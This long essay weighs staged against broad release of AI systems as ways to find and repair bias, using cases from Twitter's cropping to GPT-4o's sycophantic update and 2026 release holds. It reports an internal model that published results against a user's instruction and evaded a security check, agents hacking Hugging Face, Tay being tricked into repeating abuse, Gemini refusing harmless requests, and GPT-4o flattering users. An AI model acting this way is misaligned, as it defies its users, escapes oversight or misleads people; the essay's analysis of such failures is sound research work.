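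Sentencing a murderer based on one tweet is not an ordinary use of a chatbot, so these figures don't measure how often the prejudice affects ordinary users. Eve Fleisig and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary use in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024). They sent ChatGPT messages in ten varieties of English and asked native speakers to judge the replies. The judges found more stereotyping and condescension in replies to varieties such as Nigerian and Jamaican English than in replies to standard American or British English.

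*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) extends the method to German. Minh Duc Bui and colleagues found that all the models they tested linked dialect speakers with negative traits. Unlike Hofmann's group, they found more bias when the prompt explicitly called someone a dialect speaker. Developers' training seems to have reduced open prejudice against African Americans but not against Bavarians.

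OpenAI's name test would have missed this bias because it never changed the wording of a request. A few thousand pairs of matched texts were more useful here than millions of real conversations. The researchers ran three of their five models from published weights and reached the other two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, through OpenAI's paid interface. Their main test also required the probability of each word, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show.

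### Ordinary users and Twitter's cropped photographs

The best example of users finding a bias comes from Twitter. From 2018, the company used an algorithm to choose which part of a large photograph to show in people's feeds. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white university administrator, posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and noticed that Twitter's preview showed only Madland. Other users then tested the algorithm by putting portraits of the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a tall image. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at.

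Twitter replied that it had tested the algorithm for racial and gender bias before release and found none. The test was sensible: it joined two faces in one image and recorded which one the algorithm chose. But Twitter tried only 200 pairs for each comparison, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the preference is at least about 60 to 40.

Twitter's larger study, published in May 2021, found a 4% difference from equal treatment in favour of white people over Black people, and an 8% difference in favour of women over men. Detecting the 4% difference takes about 4,900 pairs of photographs if it means a split of 52 to 48, or about 1,200 if it means 54 to 46. Twitter could have tested that many before release, because the test needed only photographs and computing time.

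That month, Twitter began showing most single photographs uncropped in its phone apps. It also published the algorithm's code, and in the summer it offered prizes to anyone who found further biases. The winner, Bogdan Kulynych, gradually altered artificial faces he had generated and showed that the algorithm preferred faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another prizewinner found that it favoured Latin script over Arabic in images with text. Within days, a few specialists with the code had found biases that users had not publicised in more than two years.

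Advocates of broad release can still cite this case, because the company's own test had missed the bias and users' complaints led to a proper study and a repair within eight months. But this bias was unusually easy for users to test. Anyone could put two faces in one image and see at once which one Twitter chose, and thousands of people could repeat the test and post the results. To do the same with job references, Danielle would have to know that her manager had used a chatbot, obtain his notes and run them again as Daniel's. And although Twitter's fault was so visible, the complaints came more than two years after the algorithm went into use.

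### A bias that wide use did not reveal

American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), and found that Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same score.

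The researchers had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score where the hospital automatically considered people for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, while white patients had 3.8. If the software had given equally sick patients the same rank, the share of patients above that score who were Black would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

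The developer had left race out of the software's inputs, but the software used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. Hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. It predicted costs accurately for both groups, so a developer who checked only the accuracy of its cost predictions would have found nothing wrong.

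All this use had not revealed the bias. Patients who were not invited to join a programme didn't know their own scores, let alone those of white patients. Doctors saw patients individually and had no reason to compare average scores. Hospitals had completed the first three of the five steps from access to repair: they had the tool, applied it to all kinds of patients and kept the records. But nobody had compared the scores with the patients' illnesses and race, and applying the software to another 200 million people would not have supplied that comparison.

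The researchers needed access to the records, which they got from a hospital that used the software rather than from the software's developer. Researchers could study bias in chatbots the same way. A large employer that uses a chatbot to write references has the letters, knows which employees are women and may know who got a new job, so it could give researchers better evidence of bias than the chatbot's developer could.

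Real use helped reveal the bias, because the scores and illnesses came from actual patients over several years. But one hospital and about 50,000 patients were enough to find it, so a small release with good records could have revealed it before the software spread.

Obermeyer and colleagues reported their result to the developer, which confirmed it on its own data from about 3.7 million patients. Together they tried a version that predicted health as well as costs, and the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score shrank by 84%. The test showed that the developer could repair the fault, but not how many hospitals received the repair.

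### What researchers need from developers

*Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) draws on a review of published research and interviews with AI researchers about the access they need. It reports that many current tests of a model's behaviour require only sending it large numbers of prompts and reading the answers. Researchers found religious stereotypes in GPT-3 this way while OpenAI was still approving users one by one.

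But limited access had also led researchers to drop some projects, including attempts to understand behaviour that only the most capable models show. Bucknall and Trager recommend that developers offer trusted researchers a special interface with more functions than the commercial one. Several of these would help with research on bias:

- Word probabilities would let researchers use Hofmann and colleagues' method on any model.
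- Stable versions would let an auditor repeat a test and know whether the model had changed in between.
- Groups of related models, differing in size or training, would help to show where a bias comes from. OpenAI made such a comparison when it tested unfinished versions of its own models for name bias.
- Fine-tuning, or further training of the model, would let outsiders try out a repair as well as report a fault.

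The kinds of access they list cover the model and its training, but not records of how people use the model. Someone with all of that access could run the *Gender Shades* tests on a new model but could not repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' study.

Developers offered much less access than this in 2024. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, covered OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection. Some of the six brought in outsiders before release, mostly to work on risks that the company already considered important. Because developers choose whom to admit to their access programmes, they can favour research that suits their priorities or threatens their business less. Researchers often couldn't test a model without its filters, or tell exactly which version they were testing.

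Harrington and Vermeulen also found that none of the six shared any information about usage trends. Anthropic has since published summaries of what people use Claude for, but auditors can't use them to compare the answers different people received.

Researchers may also be able to get usage data through the law. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets them request data from very large online platforms to study systemic risks, and Harrington and Vermeulen think this could cover AI models built into those platforms. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics have used the Act to ask Microsoft for data that included public use of its Copilot chatbot. The review also suggests collecting conversations directly from users, much as WildChat did, to avoid depending on the developer.

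The shortage of outside data matters more if developers do little research themselves on how their systems behave in use. The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025) summarises a survey of 9,439 papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' research on safety and reliability dealt with risks that might appear once a product is in use, such as misinformation or bad medical advice. The rest covered subjects such as alignment and benchmarks.

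A company may study its users every day and publish nothing, so a count of papers can't show how much it monitors its products. The researchers also used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the papers. Their figure is better evidence of what outsiders can read than of what developers know. They argue that companies have a commercial reason to play down harms their products cause in use, and propose giving outsiders different levels of access to usage records. Outside researchers would see limited samples, approved auditors could search more widely, and regulators would get the most detail.

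### Legal protection and flaw reports

An outsider who has access can still lose it by running a test. Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that developers' terms of service, written to stop misuse, also deter honest research. They asked developers to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow rules on disclosure, and not to suspend their accounts. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers might suspend researchers' accounts and that few had an adequate appeals process.

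Some tests for bias are easier to mistake for misuse than others. Asking for two job references with different names looks like ordinary use, but trying to provoke racial abuse, or opening accounts under false names to see how a chatbot treats different users, may look like the behavior the rules are meant to stop.

Finding a fault is also of little use if nobody at the company deals with the report. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, a programme at each developer to receive the reports, and a centre to pass them on to other developers whose models may have the same flaw. Software companies have long had similar arrangements for security holes.

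Bias is harder to report through this system than a security hole, which one set of instructions may be enough to demonstrate. A useful report of biased reference letters would have to include the pairs of letters, the scoring method and enough examples to rule out chance. A shared centre would be valuable because several companies' models often have the same bias, as *Gender Shades* found. The slow progress at Amazon and Kairos suggests that telling companies about a bias would not always be enough to get it fixed.

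### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. On 16 November the company announced the first such arrangement, in which staff from four research organisations will work with its internal models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* gives their subjects as model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. According to the detailed terms quoted by thezvi, the four have these tasks:

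- Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning.
- Transluce will review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them.

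None of these descriptions mentions bias between groups of people. Goodfire's work on unwanted behaviour could include it, and so could a review of what OpenAI's tests leave out, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) as its examples. Bias was also missing from the four areas OpenAI had set out for outside assessors in September. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists these as safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious incidents of misalignment.

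The framework could cover bias with little change. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that assessors check safety claims, which OpenAI defines as specific assertions about a model's safety that can be tested with evidence. OpenAI's reported rate of harmful gender stereotypes in its name study is such a claim, and the company could ask an assessor to check the rate for each new model.

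Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff can use, and may run some of its own tests on them. That access would probably be enough for a counterfactual test of job references, which would fit easily into the six weeks. Studying real users' conversations would be harder, since the published terms mention records from training and testing but not ordinary customers' chats.

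Critics have focused on other limits. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees not on an approved list. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. These limits would hardly affect a test for bias, but they would matter to an auditor who wanted to know whether staff had reported a bias that nobody acted on.

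OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and it can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the report. Transluce may say publicly if these restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will give the full version to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it may not publish any results about models that only OpenAI uses. If Transluce found that one of those models wrote biased job references, OpenAI could fix the model before any manager sent one, but other outsiders could not check the fix until the model was released.

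## Cases of restricted and staged release

Developers have been holding back new models since 2019, and OpenAI has published several accounts of what it learned while doing so. Each account comes from the company that chose the restriction, and nobody released the same model to everyone at the same time for comparison. These cases can therefore show that people found a fault under restricted access, but not how much sooner the public would have found it.

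### GPT-2: larger versions in steps

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, publishing the weights of a larger version each time. The first, in February 2019, had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion followed in May, August and November. Anyone could download a version once it was out. In its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI says the intervals gave it time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

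Four research partners could also study the largest version of GPT-2 before its release. OpenAI announced in August that Cornell University was studying how easily the model's text could mislead people, and that the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas at Austin was working on detecting the text automatically, and the University of Oregon was studying bias.

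Cornell's results show how a staged release is supposed to work. People rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10, and the average rose from 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version to 6.72 for the next and 6.91 for the largest. The small size of the last increase made OpenAI more willing to release the largest version. The Middlebury researchers showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse" by November and went ahead with the release.

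That was weak reassurance, because OpenAI received no records of how people used the weights they downloaded, and it admitted that it couldn't know of every threat. OpenAI also hadn't released the largest version, so the public couldn't have misused it yet.

OpenAI's staff probed GPT-2 for some gender, racial and religious biases, and the company published a model card, a short document that warns users about a model's limitations. OpenAI described the probes as "not comprehensive" and called for common standards. Neither step changed the model, so OpenAI warned users about bias during the nine months of staged release but did not repair it.

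Outsiders could meanwhile study the smaller versions. In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (2019), Emily Sheng and colleagues had the smallest GPT-2 complete phrases such as "The woman worked as", and found that it portrayed some groups more negatively than others. They published this two months before OpenAI released the largest version. Testing a small version can reveal bias early, but it can't settle how biased the large one will be. In Lum and colleagues' tests of Llama 2, the ranking of the model's sizes by bias depended on the task.

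When others can copy a model, its developer can learn from holding it back only until they release their copies. OpenAI couldn't have continued the staged release of GPT-2 for long. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes one independent researcher who announced that he would release his own copy in defiance of OpenAI's caution. By November other developers had released larger language models.

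### GPT-3: a private beta on OpenAI's servers

OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's weights. From June 2020, developers and researchers could apply to use the model on OpenAI's servers, where the company could see what they did with it. OpenAI ended the waiting list in November 2021.

During that time, *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* (Abid, Farooqi and Zou, 2021) showed that GPT-3 associated Muslims with violence when it completed sentences, drew analogies and wrote stories. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reported that about 65% of GPT-3's completions about Muslims were violent, compared with about 15% for Christians, who had the next highest rate.

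The formula for comparing two error rates gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap this wide with about a dozen completions for each religion. GPT-3's developers had already mentioned the association in the paper that introduced the model, shortly before the beta. Restricted access therefore did not delay the discovery of this bias or its measurement by outsiders, but the bias was difficult to repair.

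Abid and colleagues reduced the share of violent completions to 20% by adding favourable adjectives about Muslims to the prompt, but the share was still higher than for other religions. Each user would also have to know about this remedy and apply it.

OpenAI tried a more general remedy with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it trained further to follow instructions and produce less harmful text. The training relied partly on requests from people using GPT-3 through the beta, so restricted use contributed to the remedy. InstructGPT wrote much less violent or otherwise toxic text, but general benchmarks showed no major improvement in bias. A large drop in violent text can leave the relative gap between groups unchanged. For example, if the rate of violent completions fell from 65% to 6.5% for Muslims and from 15% to 1.5% for Christians, the rate for Muslims would still be more than four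 times as high.

Later tests found that even this partial repair did not last. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, twice repeated the original experiment on InstructGPT and found few violent completions and only a weak bias. But when they used common names associated with each religion, the rate of violent completions rose several-fold and the bias against Muslims reappeared. A developer who tested only the word "Muslim" would have thought the problem nearly solved.

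ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released to the public, showed a bias many times stronger than InstructGPT's, whether or not the prompts included names. Hemmatian and colleagues suggest that further development had weakened the earlier repair, but they could not see which change in training was responsible. The case is evidence that wide use alone does not keep a known bias out of a model, and it is a good reason to repeat old tests on every new version.

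### What OpenAI learned from the beta

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) argues that the company learned far more from deployment than it could have from research alone. Before the beta, OpenAI had worried most about political influence campaigns. It later stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, some of which it had not anticipated or had expected to be rare. The misuses included advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies.

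Use of GPT-3 also showed that one of OpenAI's safeguards was mistaken. People running earlier influence campaigns had written long articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once. It then ran a pilot with a few customers who wanted longer texts, and found that the limit made little difference to how often people broke its rules. It came to suspect that short posts that spread misleading content were the greater danger. A few customers were enough to correct OpenAI's assumption because it was specific.

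OpenAI also found that existing benchmarks often missed the problems it saw in practice. Some measured only gender bias about occupations, while others grouped very different faults together as toxicity. Many used multiple-choice questions, or prompts in a style that users rarely write in. OpenAI developed new measures of toxicity and software to detect content such as hate speech, and used them to filter the training data for later models.

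Use could plausibly lead to repair in this way, but the post gives no figures for faults before and after the changes. The improvements it describes mostly concern toxic content and rule-breaking, categories that don't include a polite but lukewarm letter about Danielle.

People who favour broad release can cite the post as evidence that real users reveal what researchers fail to foresee, but for most of the two years it covers, those users needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI lists starting with a small user base as one way it reduces risk, and says it ended the waiting list after becoming more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. OpenAI doesn't date the surprises, so it is unclear how many came from approved users and how many from people who signed up after the waiting list ended.

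### DALL-E 2: a repair before wider access

DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, is a clearer example of a developer acting on bias during a restricted preview. OpenAI began the preview on 6 April 2022 with a limited number of people and added more from a waiting list. On 18 July it introduced a measure to make the generator's pictures of people more diverse. Two days later it announced that it would invite a million people from the list, and on 28 September it opened DALL-E 2 to everyone.

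OpenAI knew about the bias before the preview. Its system card, a report on a model's risks and test results, showed in April that DALL-E 2 overrepresented white people and portrayed builders as men and flight attendants as women. During the preview, early users flagged biased images, which OpenAI says helped it design and assess the new measure. Users therefore helped more with repairing the bias than with discovering it.

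The measure applied when someone asked for a picture of a person, such as a firefighter, without mentioning race or gender. OpenAI reported that, with the measure in place, people in its internal evaluation were 12 times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds.

A twelvefold improvement is hard to interpret without the starting figure. The share of favourable judgements could have risen from 1% to 12%, which would leave most sets of images lacking diversity, or from 8% to 96%. It can't have started much above 8%, because a twelvefold increase would then exceed 100%. OpenAI published neither the percentages nor separate results for different jobs or groups.

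Diversity is also only one aspect of bias. People might call DALL-E 2's images of office workers diverse if they showed equal numbers of men and women, even if the men sat at the head of the table. OpenAI had not retrained the model, either. Users soon noticed that when they asked for a person holding a sign, words such as "black" or "female" sometimes appeared in the picture, which suggested that the system was quietly adding those words to their requests.

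Federico Bianchi and colleagues later tested DALL-E 2 and found that stereotypes persisted despite OpenAI's safeguards (*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, 2023). The July measure was therefore a partial repair, though an unusually quick one. OpenAI introduced it about 15 weeks after the preview began, and most eventual users never had the earlier version.

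The preview's rules may have hidden some of the bias from outsiders. At first, OpenAI asked users not to share realistic pictures that included faces. This reduced the risk of deception, but those pictures would also have made it easiest for critics to see what kinds of people the system depicted as lawyers or nurses.

OpenAI found another bias without help from users. To keep DALL-E 2 from producing sexual and violent images, it had filtered such images out of the training data. When it compared the captions before and after filtering, it found that "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%, because the filter had removed proportionately more pictures of women. OpenAI then gave greater weight to some of the remaining images to restore the balance. A user might have noticed that women were missing from some pictures, but could not have traced this to the filter.

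Stability AI also staged the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, offering it first on the company's own servers in 2022 and planning to publish the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), someone leaked the weights after 12 days. Research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks to years, so the leak left Stability AI little time to learn from the first stage.

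### Internal use that exposed untested failures

In 2026 OpenAI learned about serious failures in a model while only its own staff had access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July, describes the model, which can work alone on a difficult problem for hours or days. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a technical barrier, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case it published results outside the company after a user had told it to share them only internally. In another, it evaded a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

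OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. They suited models that finish quickly, and many safety controls judged one action at a time, whereas the new model could reach a forbidden result through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI then went through these stages:

1. It suspended internal access to the model.
2. It wrote new tests based on the failures.
3. It trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
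4. It built a monitor that follows the whole course of a task and can stop it.
5. It replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place.
6. It restored limited access and continued to monitor the model.

In the replays, the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. When the post was published, several weeks after access resumed, OpenAI had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards. But it gives no numbers for the replays, and the people who built the safeguards also judged how serious the misses were.

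OpenAI presents the episode as a success for iterative deployment, arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Advocates of restriction can reply that the company found the failures, and at least partly repaired them, without giving the public access. Both are right about this case. The failures appeared only when the model did long, realistic tasks, but it could do those tasks for a small number of employees under close observation.

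OpenAI's own examples make the need for real use a little less clear. The model published the results during an internal evaluation based on a public benchmark, and the private solutions it tried to obtain also belonged to an evaluation. So some of the evidence came from long tests, although OpenAI's standard safety tests had missed the problem. Longer safety tests might have revealed these failures even earlier, and a developer now knows to design them.

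Restricting the model to staff also did not protect everyone else from its mistakes, because a model that can act on other people's computers can harm people who have never had access to it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the results that the model had published, but other researchers had already seen them and used the method in their own entries. That did little harm, but the hack of Hugging Face in the same month was much more serious, and Mills reports that unreleased models were responsible for it too.

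OpenAI's post doesn't mention bias, and the same arrangement would probably be poor at finding it. The company's monitor looks for a model that crosses a boundary, and writing Danielle a weaker reference doesn't cross one. But turning each failure into a new test would work just as well for bias, once somebody has found an example.

### Claude Mythos and the June 2026 order

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it feared that people could misuse the model's hacking abilities. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and had probably given up much of a several-month lead over its competitors. Only Anthropic's staff had the model until April, when its roughly 50 partner organisations also got access.

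In June, Anthropic introduced Fable 5, designed for the public, and Mythos 5, which used the same new model with some of the safeguards lifted. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic responded by disabling both systems for all users. Two weeks later, according to a Reuters report in TechCentral, the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations and was moving towards allowing Fable 5 as well. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

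An order that excludes people by nationality is especially unhelpful for finding bias, because it removes many of the users whose names and languages American testers are likely to overlook.

### GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 at the US government's request. It gave the model to a small group of vetted partners, whose names it shared with the government but not the public. Officials wanted early access to look for threats such as cyberattacks and military misuse. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and expected to release the model more widely within weeks.

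Sam Altman agreed that extensive testing was needed but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI also warned that this kind of process could keep useful tools from developers, businesses and security specialists, and said it should not become permanent. That month, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme that lets developers offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them.

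Thirty days is more than enough time to run a counterfactual test of job references, but the government would have to ask someone to run one, and its stated concerns were about national security.

Google also restricted initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, a model it announced on 30 September, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

### Anthropic's hold on general release

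On 30 November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. The company had found that its misuse classifiers, the software that detects attempts to use a model for harm, were not good enough for more capable models, and the pause is to last until it has improved them. Amodei gave no end date in the passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

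The same essay describes two other delays. Anthropic limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. It also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical employees to work that includes alignment. Unlike the hold on general release, neither delay keeps a finished model from the public.

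In early December the hold was still in place, but people could use the Claude models that Anthropic had already released. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in recent months. Tech Trenches is sceptical of the announcement, partly because Anthropic released its commercial products as usual. But the continued sales help with finding faults, because they supply recent conversations that Anthropic could replay with the unreleased models.

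Mills describes a proposal to keep the best models internal permanently and give outsiders products based on them, for uses such as science, mathematics and business. Outsiders could test each product for bias, but they couldn't detect a bias in some other task until the company built a product for that task.

### Who chose the users, and for what

The reasons for these restrictions in 2026 were hacking, national security, misuse and loss of control, not bias. The reports by Reuters, Johnson and Scripps News don't mention users finding bias during a restricted period, or anyone fixing it. System cards often include bias scores, but these usually come from the developer's own tests, so they don't show what the chosen partners noticed.

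This absence may mean that the models had little bias in the tasks that partners gave them, or that partners found some and told only the developer. It is at least as likely that nobody looked for bias, because the developers and officials chose partners for other purposes.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report on models that developers adapt for many purposes, recommends outside audits during a staged release but warns that the early users may not reveal everything that people will do with a model. It suggests that a neutral third party choose some of these users, to bring in a wider range of uses. Auditors would then also have less reason to fear losing access if they shared unflattering results.

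The GPT-5.6 preview gave a third party a say over access, but this proposal calls for a different kind of third party. A government that vets partners for security will tend to favour large, established organisations in its own country, whereas a board looking for bias would also admit groups such as careers advisers and immigrant organisations.

### What experts thought of staged deployment

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* gives some evidence of how specialists rate staged release against other precautions. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts, including specialists in discrimination and bias, about 27 measures that developers could take. They defined staged deployment as starting with few users and applications, then widening access as rigorous monitoring increases confidence that the model is safe. Their definition also requires a developer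 to go through these stages on its own servers before publishing a model's weights.

At least 91% of the experts considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible. The researchers chose eight priorities based on how many experts agreed that a measure would work against all four risks in the survey, including harmful bias and discrimination, and how often experts included it in their preferred combination of ten. Staged deployment was not among the eight. The priorities included two steps to take before deployment: outside audits, with 62% to 87% agreement depending on the risk, and risk assessments, with 70% to 86%. Reporting incidents and sharing security information had the highest agreement, at 70% to 91%.

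Many of the experts may still have supported staged deployment, since a measure could have many supporters and miss the list. The survey also recorded opinions, not results. It asked the experts to assume that the law required each measure and that competent regulators oversaw it, which was not true of any of the releases described here. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry, where people have the most experience of running such releases.

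Staged deployment lets a developer detect a fault early, while it affects few people and the developer can still withdraw the model. DALL-E 2's preview and OpenAI's internal trial are examples of such early detection. However, staged deployment can miss risks that appear only when users are more numerous or more varied than in the early stages. A developer can choose a varied group of first users, but it can't reproduce the effect of a hundred million users with a thousand testers.

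## Cases of broad release followed by public failure

Several companies have released an AI system to the public and then had to withdraw or restrict it within weeks. Users found the faults in these systems quickly, as advocates of broad release can fairly point out. Whether the companies needed a public release to find them depends on what they had tested beforehand and what a smaller trial would have shown.

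### Tay and Bing chat

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It was soon posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised that Friday (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

Lee's apology, Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), says the company had built filters, run user studies with varied groups and stress-tested the bot, but had overlooked the kind of coordinated attack that followed. One of the attackers' tricks was to tell Tay to repeat whatever they typed. A few testers asked to make Tay say something vile would probably have tried that. Microsoft never repaired Tay for public use, though it accidentally put the bot back online a week later, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

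In February 2023, Microsoft began giving people on a waiting list access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them, and it urged the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each because long ones were more likely to go wrong.

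Microsoft had already run smaller trials. It told The Verge that it started testing an earlier chatbot, code-named Sydney, in India in late 2020. A November 2022 post on Microsoft's support forum complains of rude replies from a chatbot with almost the same name. This evidence is thin because it comes from one user, and outsiders don't know how closely that model resembled the one Microsoft launched. If the complaint was genuine, a small trial had exposed the fault, but the complaint did not lead to a repair in time.

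### Gemini's images of people

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people in early February 2024. Image generators often reproduce stereotypes, as DALL-E 2 did when it showed builders as men, and Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people instead. Users were soon sharing its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings. Gizmodo (2024) reported that they also complained that it seemed unwilling to depict white people. The pictures went viral about three weeks after the launch, and Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people that same week, according to Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*.

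A senior Google executive explained the failure the next day. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gives two causes:

- Google's tuning didn't allow for requests where a range of people is wrong. Someone who asks for football players may want to see different ethnicities, but someone who asks for a particular historical scene wants an accurate one.
- Over time, the model became far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive.

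The second error arose from an attempt to correct a different bias. It fits the definition of bias well if Gemini refused to draw a white family but readily drew a Black one. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a note to staff that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2024).

A much smaller trial would probably have found both errors. Suppose Gemini refused 80% of requests for pictures of white people and 5% of requests for pictures of other groups. Ten requests of each kind would almost certainly reveal the gap. A single request for a picture of a Viking would have revealed the historical errors. Anyone who tunes a model to vary people's ethnicity also has an obvious reason to check cases where variety would be wrong.

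Raghavan doesn't describe the tests Google ran before launch, so it is unclear whether anyone there had seen such pictures. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told a group of developers in March that the main cause was a lack of thorough testing. In his note, Pichai promised better launch procedures, evaluations and red-teaming.

The repair took about six months. In late August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that pictures of people would return with a new image model, Imagen 3. They came back first for paying subscribers, in English, as an "early access version". Google said it had improved its tests and red-teaming, and would listen to these early users as it gradually widened access. The company had switched to a staged release after a broad one failed. During the repair, nobody could use Gemini to make a picture of a teacher or a nurse, so users lost much of what a restriction would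 have denied them anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran a small trial before it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the results encouraged it to release a faulty model. The new version, released over 24 and 25 April 2025, was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

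OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out what the company knew before the release:

- Automated tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with other users', a small number of people tried the update and seemed to like it.
- Some of the experts who try out each model by hand said that its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were worried about its tone and style.

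OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. But none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The company had to weigh good scores against a few testers' impressions, and it released the update because the users in the trial had responded well. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) he found it concerning that the company had released a model whose goals differed so clearly from the ones the company wanted it to have.

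OpenAI's A/B test measured whether users liked the answers. Many people like flattery, so the model's flattery looked like an improvement. Testing with more users would have measured their approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision, but it would not have made the fault easier to detect.

The public release produced a large number of complaints in users' own words, which the trial had not. A small trial that asked people to describe the model's behaviour would probably have produced similar complaints, since the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations. OpenAI now plans to have volunteers try some updates and comment on them before launch. It has also promised to block a release over a model's behaviour even if the A/B test looks good.

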